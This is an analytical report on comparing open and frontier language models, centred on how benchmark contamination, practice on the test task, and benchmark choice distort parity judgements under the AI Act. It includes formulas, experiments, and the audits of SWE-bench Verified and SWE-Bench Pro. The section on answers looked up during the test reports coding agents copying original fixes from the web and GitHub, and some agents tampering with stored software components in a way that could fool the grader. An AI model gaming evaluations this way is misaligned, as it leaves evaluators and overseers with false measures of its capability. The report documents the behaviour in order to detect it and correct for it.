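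In Amin's data, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, is 0.6 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench and 0.8 behind on GPQA Diamond, or about three software problems and two science questions. On the ECI, however, it scores 151.6, compared with 155.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after it.

Epoch AI's index scores are uncertain, with ranges of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 155.8 to 167.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Overlapping ranges make the gap between a particular pair of models less certain than the average over several months, but they don't prove that the two are equal, since some of the uncertainty may affect both scores in the same way. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months, which it equated with about 7 points. Its *Open-weight models* dates that estimate to October 2025. The change since then is small, so it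 is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points would take about seven months to close, not four. Part of the discrepancy may come from how the lag is measured. A backward-looking lag is the time since a closed model first reached the level of today's best open model. For Kimi K2.6, it was at least five months, because Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. A forward-looking lag is the time open models will need to reach the level of today's best closed model, which can't be known until one does.

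*How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis that discusses this distinction, also warns of a bias in such estimates. The first model to pass a given score often got there partly by luck. If evaluators test more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances at a lucky early result, and the open models' lag looks longer than it is.

The lag also varies by skill. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind in September 2026, and in October Epoch AI put their lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Open models could therefore trail by an average of four months in general capability but by much more in a field that matters for systemic risk.

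Some of these open models fall below the AI Act's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half the threshold. The model scores 148.2 on the ECI, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, the leading closed model of August 2025, and 154.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already available when Kimi K2.5 came out. To designate such a model for its capabilities, the Commission would have to argue that a model about 6 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro still counts as a match. Kimi K2.5's score of 87.6% on GPQA Diamond would make that argument look easier than it should.

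### Old tests for weaker models, new tests for stronger ones

The two models in a dispute often have few benchmark scores in common, so outsiders lack the results they need to compare them. Developers of frontier models gain little from reporting another score above 90% on an old test, so they publish results on newer ones. Developers of weaker models report the old tests because their models do well on them.

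Agarwal and Jain, who work at an Indian government agency, documented this pattern in August 2026. They gathered published scores for Indian models, three mid-sized foreign models and four frontier models: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Their tables list 30 benchmarks, excluding tests of Indian languages. Of these, 18 have scores only for frontier or mid-sized models, four have scores only for Indian models, and three have no scores for any surveyed model. The remaining five have published scores for both a frontier model and an Indian one.

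The table below shows those five and the four reported only for Indian models. All the Indian scores are for two models from one company, Sarvam AI.

| Benchmark | Best frontier score | Best mid-sized score | Best Indian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Not reported | Not reported | 90.6% |
| MATH-500 | Not reported | Not reported | 98.6% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | Not reported | Not reported | 92.1% |
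| MBPP (short programming tasks) | Not reported | Not reported | 92.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6% | Not reported | 81.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 82.6% | Not reported | 71.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1% | 87.2% | 78.7% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 91.2% | 77.1% | 49.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 46.0% | 11.2% |

Sarvam's models trail the frontier by 10 to 54 points on the five shared tests, though a reader who saw only the first four rows might take them for frontier models. The paper calls GPQA Diamond the one general-knowledge benchmark that all three groups report, and elsewhere calls BrowseComp the only such benchmark in the whole study, but its tables show three. So the groups still share a few benchmarks, but none in fields such as cybersecurity, image understanding and multi-step software work.

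A missing score does not show that a model is weak, because the developer may not have run the test or may have kept the result private. Agarwal and Jain make this point about the Indian models, and it applies equally to frontier ones. They found published cybersecurity results for only two of the four frontier models. They also found that Anthropic had published no results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, though Claude Opus 5 led another software benchmark. They relied entirely on published figures and did not record the settings behind each score.

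The column of best frontier scores also complicates a parity finding because it combines results from three models. Claude Opus 5 has the top score on MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and Kimi K3 on BrowseComp. A model that had to match the whole column would be compared with a composite that may be stronger than any real model. Comparing it with one named model would be fairer, but published scores for that model may cover only some of the five tests.

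Several earlier frontier models have published MMLU scores above 90%, so Sarvam's 90.6% would appear to match models that are no longer the most advanced. Running today's frontier models on MMLU would fill in the missing scores, but they would probably tie near the ceiling too. Running the weaker models on newer tests would be more useful. For instance, ARC-AGI-3 still separated the leading models in September 2026, and no Indian model in the survey had a published score on it.

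## How do test questions get into training, and how far do they raise scores?

Many of the benchmarks that developers quote, including MMLU and MATH-500, are publicly available, usually with the answers, so the programs that collect web pages for training language models can download them too. Contamination may therefore explain part of a high score on such a test. How much it distorts a comparison between models depends on how many of the questions were in each model's training data, how often they appeared, and at what point in training.

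### Routes into the training data

Test questions can enter a language model's training at any stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller set of example questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that usually have checkable results, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely.

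The simplest way for test questions to get into training data is through web pages that copy them word for word. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and, for 13.8% of them, found both the correct answer and much of the question's wording in the results. A web crawler could have collected this text, but the search doesn't establish that any particular model was trained on it. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, checked training data directly and found that about 10% of the translation examples they wanted to use as a test were already in the public text collections they planned to train on.

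Copies can also enter at the later stages of training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. The reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers reported Olmo 3's score. The developers have since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues say it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, because outsiders can't run this check on models whose training data is secret.

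Developers commonly try to remove test questions by searching the training data for matching strings of text. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists material that such a search can miss: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions, synthetic data and text "distilled" from other models. Distillation means training one model on another's output, so a question that the first model memorised could reach the second without either developer noticing. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) adds translations. Blog posts and teaching materials that work through a benchmark problem are another source, and may help a model more than the bare question because they explain how to get the answer.

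Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much gets past the filters by searching for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. For instance, one MBPP question asks for a Python function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained different code that does this. They searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data and 1% of its pretraining data. Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the questions in a test drawn from the programming site CodeForces. They then tried several developers' published filtering methods, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

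Whether all of this counts as contamination is debatable. MBPP consists of basic programming exercises, and any Python course might cover flattening a list. A model that learned it from a course has acquired a useful skill. A duplicate of an original, difficult problem would be harder to explain this way, and the CodeForces search did find fewer duplicates for harder problems. But developers now often generate reworded training examples in bulk. Olmo 3's pretraining data largely lacks these, so the rate of duplicates in other companies' data may be higher.

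Training tasks for agents, models that carry out multi-step work on a computer, need a similar check. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared the instructions of all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. The comparison left out the tests' reference answers, so it would not catch a training task that reveals only an answer.

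Reddy M and Karmakar also mention deliberate inclusion, where a developer trains on test questions to climb a leaderboard. This would have the same effect on the score as accidental inclusion.

### Practising a type of task

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without training it on the benchmark's questions. For a multiple-choice test, the developer can train the model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions in similar subjects. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". It isn't contamination, because the model isn't trained on the test questions, and they don't regard it as malpractice. But it distorts comparisons, since a model with more practice can look more capable than one with less.

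Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use MMLU as their main example. Newer models appear to score higher on it than older models that used the same amount of pretraining compute. To adjust for differences in practice, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same task-relevant data before testing them. Accuracy then rose with compute in the same way for both generations, so the newer models' apparent advantage on MMLU seems to have come from better preparation for that kind of test.

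Whether such practice should count towards parity depends on what the model learned. Practice at fixing software probably makes a model better at it, which users want, but getting better at choosing between four lettered options is of little use outside an exam. The AI Act does not cover this question. Giving both models the same practice would make a comparison fairer, but an outside evaluator can do this only if the models' parameters are public or the provider allows fine-tuning.

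### How exposure changes a score

A simple formula shows what contamination can do to a score. Let c be the exposure rate, the share of the benchmark's items that the model met in training. Let p be its true success rate, meaning its success on questions it has not seen, and m its success rate on the questions it has seen. Then:

observed score = (1 − c)p + cm

Suppose a candidate model has a true success rate of 70%, but 40% of the test questions were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right. Its score is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 95% = 80%. An uncontaminated reference model with a true success rate of 80% would get the same score, so the test would miss a real difference of 10 points. If 60% of the questions had been in the candidate's training data, it would score 85% and appear to be the better model.

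The inflation, or observed score minus true success rate, is c(m − p). It is largest for a weak model on a hard test, where p is low. Inflation hides a gap between two models completely when the exposure rate c equals the gap divided by (m − p). On the hard 198-question test described earlier, the candidate scored 37.8% and the reference model 62.2%. With m at 95%, the candidate would need to have seen about 43% of the questions in training to match the reference model's score.

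Contamination can also hide a difference between models when both are equally exposed. If both models in the first example saw the same 40% of the questions in training and get 95% of those right, the reference model scores 86% and the candidate 80%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, because exposure multiplies it by (1 − c). On a test of 198 questions, the gap would fall from about 2.3 standard errors to about 1.6, so it would no longer be statistically significant.

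These calculations treat m as known, but it is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. If a question appeared only once, early in pretraining, the model may have retained nothing useful from it, in which case m equals p and the exposure has no effect. Singh therefore separates whether exposure happened from how much it changed the score. Most evidence on the size of the change comes from experiments in which researchers put test questions into the training data themselves.

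### Repetition and model size

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks through the training text and kept 10,000 questions out for comparison. Some of the inserted questions appeared four times and others up to 144 times. Each model in the runs below was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, called the "Chinchilla" amount after a model whose developers found that this ratio used compute most efficiently. The last column applies the formula above to a test with 40% of its questions seen four times.

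| Parameters | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times | Score if 40% seen 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% | 44.6% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% | 49.1% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% | 55.4% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% | 58.3% |

With that much exposure, the 350-million-parameter model would score 49.1%, almost the same as an uncontaminated model more than twice its size (49.2%). Four copies of each exposed question would be enough to produce this false match.

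The table also shows that shared contamination can widen the gap between two models as well as narrow it. The gap narrows when both models get nearly all the seen questions right, as they do after 144 copies. After four copies, the larger model has retained more than the smaller one, so the gap widens. If the 350-million-parameter and 774-million-parameter models had both seen 40% of the questions four times, they would score 49.1% and 55.4%, a gap of 6.3 points, compared with 4.4 on unseen questions. An evaluator who knows only that two models had the same exposure can't tell whether it widened or narrowed the gap.

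Other studies have also found larger effects in larger models. Kocyigit and colleagues trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, with translation test examples inserted 1, 10 or 100 times. They scored the translations mainly with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When the source text and its translation appeared together, contamination raised the larger model's scores by up to 30 points and the smaller one's by up to about 9. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much as the smaller one. Most of the gain was specific to the contaminated test, where scores rose by up to 26 points more than on a fresh test from the following year.

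In the same experiments, leaking only the source texts or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects. For three languages almost absent from the rest of the training data, even 100 copies of the complete examples made no real difference. A model apparently needs some competence in a task before training on the answers can raise its score.

The number of copies needed to raise scores also depends on the type of answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems for which the model has to write out a solution. Scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models with ten copies or fewer, then jumped towards the maximum at around 100. Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter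 model gained 11 points from only four copies of multiple-choice questions. A model can pick the right option from a faint memory, but to reproduce a long solution it has to get every step right. The size of the inflation also depends partly on the settings of the test. Schaeffer and colleagues found that at 1,000 copies, adding randomness to the model's choice of words could cut the score about fortyfold.

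Models this small can't solve competition mathematics at all, so every success came from memory. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of memorization, but this limits what we can infer about a frontier model, which can solve most MATH problems anyway and might need only a hint on the rest.

Fewer copies are enough to raise scores during fine-tuning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2%, so including the tests gave more than half of that improvement with a dataset about a hundredth of the size.

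In this experiment, the model had seen every question three times and still got only 53.3% right. The 95% in the worked example is therefore at the high end and corresponds to heavy repetition. With a p of 42.5%, an m of 53.3% and an exposure rate of 40%, the inflation would be about 4 points, which is more than the gap between the first and fifth models on GPQA Diamond.

*LeakScale* has the tightest controls of these experiments. Singh wrote 2,048 small database and Python tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on a private fact that the task didn't reveal, so a model that hadn't been trained on the fact could only guess. He fine-tuned two versions of each model, giving each version half of the facts, with 32 copies of every fact in each of two formats. He could then compare exposed and unexposed performance on the same task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to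 10.7 points above the chance level of 25%.

Model size had no consistent effect in Singh's experiment. Gemma 4 31B gained more than Mistral 7B on the database tasks (10.7 points against 3.2) but less on the Python tasks (4.3 against 7.2). Singh applied the fine-tuned changes at only 28% to 44% of full scale, which presumably weakened the effects. The experiment is good evidence that exposure raises scores, but it is not good evidence of how much a typical leak adds.

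### Gains on reworded and unseen questions

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, even for models that had seen the originals hundreds of times. But Singh found that rewording his tasks left the gains almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, and that renaming the tables and data fields left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points.

The two results are compatible because the models had learned different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had memorised long passages, which a new wording no longer triggered, while Singh's models had learned a short fact that was still the right answer in the reworded task. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also describes research suggesting that models can piece together a memory from several partly overlapping texts. If so, counting exact copies understates how often a model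 has effectively seen a question.

Exposure can raise scores on questions that the model has not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on that half and to 87% on the other half. Its score on a related test, True Detective, did not improve. The researchers call this "shallow generalization", a gain that extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to similar benchmarks. But Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, so that test may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. In programming, training on semantic duplicates of MBPP questions also raised the score on another benchmark, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like real learning.

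They repeated the MuSR experiment with an amount of contamination meant to be realistic. From the Olmo 3 data, they estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. They therefore wrote four variants of each of 125 MuSR questions and put these 500 into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, Qwen3-8B scored 13.2 points higher than a version trained on clean data on the questions that had variants in the set, and 9.9 points higher on those that did not.

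The formula above assumes that exposure doesn't change scores on the unseen questions. With half the test exposed, it predicts a rise of 6.6 points in the total score, but the actual rise was about 11.5. A developer that reports its model saw only a small share of a benchmark may therefore still underestimate the inflation.

The dose may be too high for most benchmarks, though. It is based on elementary programming exercises, which are common in any large collection of code, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions in the Olmo 3 data they searched. Over ten passes, the model also trained on variants of each exposed question 40 times.

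Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a more basic objection, which is that developers may reasonably try to cover every common task in training, and users who get a right answer have no reason to care how the model learned it. That would be a fair defence of a product, but it is less convincing as support for a finding that a model matches the frontier. Under recital 111, benchmarks should predict a model's generality, and a gain confined to one benchmark predicts little about performance on other tasks.

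### Forgetting during later training

There is also good evidence that exposure to test questions often stops mattering as training continues. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions for a short period early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued with new text. After a further five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, the model did no better on questions it had seen, even 144 times, than on questions it hadn't. In OLMo-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, four copies of each question raised accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training.

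*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment on the small model and also finds substantial forgetting. A significant difference remained for the questions seen 144 times, but the researchers suspect this was because the groups of questions differed in some systematic way, not because of contamination.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. Each step also changes the parameters in response to the current text, and later shrinking wears away that change. The fraction of it that directly remains after further steps is:

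remaining fraction = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₙλ)

Here γ is the learning rate at each later step, which controls how large the changes are, and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, about 5% would remain after 100,000 steps. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of exposure faded faster than this formula predicts. Using it as a cautious estimate for larger models, they concluded that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The estimate doesn't show that Llama 3 405B has forgotten any of the other 90%.

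Forgetting also requires new text. When the researchers kept repeating the same 100 million tokens instead, part of the effect remained. Bordt and colleagues found that copies spread evenly through training had a more lasting effect than copies bunched together, and so did Kocyigit and colleagues, who regard an even spread as more realistic. In one of their runs with 100 copies, a peak of about 70 BLEU points had fallen only to about 40 after 100,000 more steps.

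All of these results on forgetting concern pretraining. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come later, so little training follows in which the model could forget what it saw, and the ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's data were in the reinforcement-learning set. A provider who argues that its model has forgotten a benchmark would need to show when the model saw it and how much new material came afterwards. Later fine-tuning can weaken a memory. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned heavily contaminated models on MATH's separate training questions, the models got worse at predicting the test solutions. But these models were very small, and none of the experiments described here used a model of frontier size.

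Developers' own estimates differ too much to show how far contamination raises scores. Bordt and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers estimated that contamination may have raised its scores by up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another, while GPT-4's developers concluded that contamination had very little effect on their results.

### Is a stable ranking enough?

Contamination would matter less if it raised scores without changing how the models ranked. The classic evidence for this comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) used new test sets to check whether years of work on the same images had produced misleading scores. On one version, the top 13 models scored 0.5 to 1.0 points lower than on the original, but none moved more than one place in the ranking.

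This is only indirect evidence about language models. ImageNet has a separate set of training images, so the concern was that researchers had repeatedly chosen designs that did well on the test images, not that the models had trained on them. There is also a counterexample for language models. Reddy M and Karmakar cite MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU rebuilt with strict measures against contamination, on which scores fell and the ranking changed.

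Under the exposure formula, if every model has the same c and m, the gaps shrink but the order stays the same, so a stable ranking does not show that the scores are free of contamination. If exposure differs between models, the order can change, as when the candidate with a true success rate of 70% scored 85%.

Someone choosing the best model may need only the ranking, but a parity finding also depends on the size of the gap. A candidate that ranks just below the reference model on both an old test and a fresh one could be one point behind or twenty. A ranking also puts one model first even when two are equally good. The two best ImageNet models both scored 96.2% on the original test, then swapped places on the new one, scoring 95.6% and 95.7%.

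If the candidate scores lower on several fresh tests, that is reasonable evidence of a gap. The Act doesn't say how large a gap must be before a model no longer "matches" the most advanced ones, so the Commission and the provider would still have to argue about its size. With the shared exposure in the earlier example, the ranking would support the provider, but the measured gap would be only 6 points when the real one is 10. To measure the full gap, someone would have to test both models on questions that neither has seen, or know enough about each model's exposure to correct the old scores.

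## How can contamination be shown in a particular model?

To correct a contaminated score, an evaluator has to know which test questions were in the model's training data and how much they raised its score. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders mostly look for evidence in the model's outputs. These methods can wrongly flag a test as contaminated or miss real contamination.

In a dispute under the AI Act, errors in contamination tests can favour a provider that is trying to stay out of the systemic-risk class. If a test wrongly found contamination in the provider's own model, the result would support the provider's case that its scores are inflated. Missing contamination in the reference model would also help the provider, because its own model would seem further behind than it is.

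### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test questions. This requires all of the training data, including the data used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The usual way is to split each question into overlapping strings of words and look for the same strings in the training text.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes such a search for GPT-3, using strings of up to 13 words. It flagged more than 90% of the questions on three reading-comprehension tests. When the researchers checked matches by hand, they found the passages in the training data but not the questions and answers. String searches also miss most reworded duplicates, as Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data.

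An exact copy of a question and its answer in the training data is much better evidence. It shows that the model was exposed to them, and anyone with the same data can check. The model may not have retained the question by the time it was tested, though, because models can forget material from early in pretraining.

A provider can search its own training data, but the reference model usually belongs to a competitor. Unless the Commission's AI Office uses its power to demand training records, the provider has to study that model from the outside.

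### Completing questions from memory

An outsider with only ordinary access to a model can give it the beginning of a test question and ask for the rest. A correct continuation suggests that the model memorized the question if nobody could have guessed it. Someone who had never seen the question but had a 50% chance of guessing each next word would get 20 in a row right about once in a million attempts. The end of "How many apples does she have left?" is easy to guess, so reproducing it is very weak evidence of memorization.

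A model that fails to complete a text may still have trained on it. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this completion method on 11 open models whose training data is public. They gave each model 50 tokens of a text and measured how closely the next 50 tokens it produced matched the original. They report accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen collection of texts from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The method averaged 0.73, but reached only 0.53 on OLMo 1B.

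Completion was central to a 2025 dispute about Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when the rewards were correct. Their explanation was that the training brought out a useful habit from pretraining, which was to reason in computer code.

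Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that a Qwen2.5 model had memorized questions from the MATH-500 benchmark. When they gave it the first 60% of each question, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the rest exactly in 3.8% of cases. On questions from a May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen2.5 model completed none exactly.

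This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 saw many MATH-500 questions in training. If it were just good at predicting how mathematics questions continue, it should have completed at least some of those on the newer test. Wu and colleagues also found that only correct rewards brought steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which supports their account of the random rewards. But the model may have both memorized the questions and had the coding habit, and neither team's results give a MATH-500 score corrected for memorization.

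The technology site Geeky Gadgets repeats a different claim about Qwen 2.5, that its score on SST-2 fell from 90% to 30–40% once contamination was accounted for. The article names no study. SST-2 requires a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, so guessing would score about 50%. The lower figure is therefore not a plausible estimate of the model's real ability.

### Faulty tests and recalled fixes in SWE-bench Verified

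The best-known recent audit is of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from public Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed. Its fix passes if it satisfies hidden tests that programmers wrote for the original fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports separate findings on faulty tests and contamination.

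OpenAI looked for faulty tests in 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct repair need not have, such as a function name missing from the description. For another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include.

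The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had already struggled with, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% in April 2026, so models evidently can pass some of the 82.

A model can pass by remembering the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's researchers had thought almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web software in question, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A faulty problem can therefore favour the model that remembers more about the project.

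To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 knew the original repair for each problem and had 15 turns to draw out details. Another AI model graded the answers, OpenAI checked whether GPT-5 had given away hints, and people reviewed the strongest examples. For certain problems, all three models reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the problem description.

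OpenAI does not report how many problems this happened on, so the finding doesn't give an exposure rate. Recalling one problem can add at most 0.2 points to a score.

The published examples also vary in strength. Gemini received only a problem's ID number and wrote out the description and the repair, which it could hardly have worked out from the number. GPT-5.2 received a line of the description that already implied most of the repair. Claude quoted several lines of code and the comment above them word for word, but the original repair had deleted those lines. They were already in the project's public code, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the repair.

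*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) distinguishes "instance-specific memorization", which is recall of a particular bug and its repair, from "repository-bias memorization", which is unequal familiarity with different projects. Knowing Django well is a real skill, but a benchmark drawn from 12 famous projects may overstate how well a model would do on an unfamiliar one.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models recall these problems. They showed models each problem's description piece by piece, and human experts judged whether the models came up with details they had not yet been shown. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the problems. This appears to include cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it might have been able to do just from familiarity with the project. Models recalled code from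 the repair, or details of its tests, on more than 18% of the problems, which is better evidence that they had been exposed to those particular problems.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for its announcement, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's evidence began with its own model, and the company recommended another public benchmark as a replacement.

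### The retreat from SWE-Bench Pro

That replacement was SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 longer tasks. GPT-5 had questioned models about this benchmark in the same way and found fewer and milder signs of memorization, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, after the audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers found 249, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified. The audit did not test whether models had memorized the fixes, so the withdrawal is not evidence that SWE-Bench Pro is contaminated.

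In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a revised edition with 642 tasks. They repaired 391 of the original tasks and removed 89, or 66% in total. Their figure is much higher than OpenAI's partly because it includes 223 tasks in which they changed only the files that run or read the tests. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the new edition and 98.0% on 51 tasks selected as hard, where the weakest system they tried scores 52.9%.

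### Answers looked up during the test

Some high scores on SWE-Bench Pro came from models that searched for the original fix while taking the test. This differs from contamination because the answer need not have been in the training data, but it can also make a model falsely appear to match the frontier.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro for Cursor, a company that sells coding tools and develops its own models. At its highest effort setting, the model solved 87.1% of the problems under the usual conditions and 73.0% when Jain removed the project's history and restricted internet access. Geeky Gadgets reported this as a 14% drop, but it was 14.1 percentage points, or about 16% of the original score. Because Jain changed both conditions together, the drop does not show the effect of internet access alone.

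The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, while Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7. Look-up can therefore change how models compare. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test in several programming languages, Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 79.2% and 79.0% under the usual conditions, but 71.6% and 75.2% with the restrictions. The test has only 300 tasks, so the 3.6-point gap is about one standard error and this example is suggestive at best. Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.4 also shrank, from 12.2 points to 6.8.

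Look-up is easier to prove than contamination because a transcript lists the agent's commands. Jain had an AI model read all 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8, and it classified 63% of the successful repairs as copies of a known answer, mostly found on the public web. If that is right, Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of all tasks by copying. Its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions, so it could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks unaided.

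Dan and colleagues similarly found that a frontier model copied the original repair from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks, and that 237 of its solutions still passed after they blocked the site. A transcript can prove that a model copied an answer, but the evaluator has to rerun the test with the source blocked to find out whether the model needed to copy.

The rerun also needs controls. Dan and colleagues report that some agents without network access tampered with stored software components instead, which could fool the grader. They now apply each repair to a clean copy of the project before running the tests. These controls don't address memorization during training, and the original repairs are public, so Claude Opus 5's score of 99.4% may still include memorized repairs.

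A task description can also contain the answer. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a 2024 study of one agent and model found this leakage in 32.67% of the agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench. The model reads the answer during the test, so neither a training cutoff nor blocked internet access would prevent this. The figure describes only that system and can't be used to estimate the rate for others.

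### Preference for the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for exposure with a calculable false-alarm rate. The test relies on the order of the questions in a benchmark's published file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file should assign it a higher probability than another order only by chance.

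The evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for many random orders. In the simplest version, the p-value, or chance of so high a rank for a model that never saw the file, is:

p = (1 + number of random orders that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random orders)

If the published order ranks above all 999 random ones, p is 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who calls a model contaminated only when p is below 1% will wrongly flag at most one clean model in a hundred, however good those models are at the task.

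The guarantee fails if the questions were published in a meaningful order, such as by topic or difficulty, because many models would assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. The test can also miss real exposure, since it detects memory of neighbouring questions and a model may have been trained on the questions separately or in another order. Oren and colleagues detected contamination in a model of 1.4 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions that had appeared only a few times in its training data. Their audit of five publicly available models found little evidence of widespread contamination.

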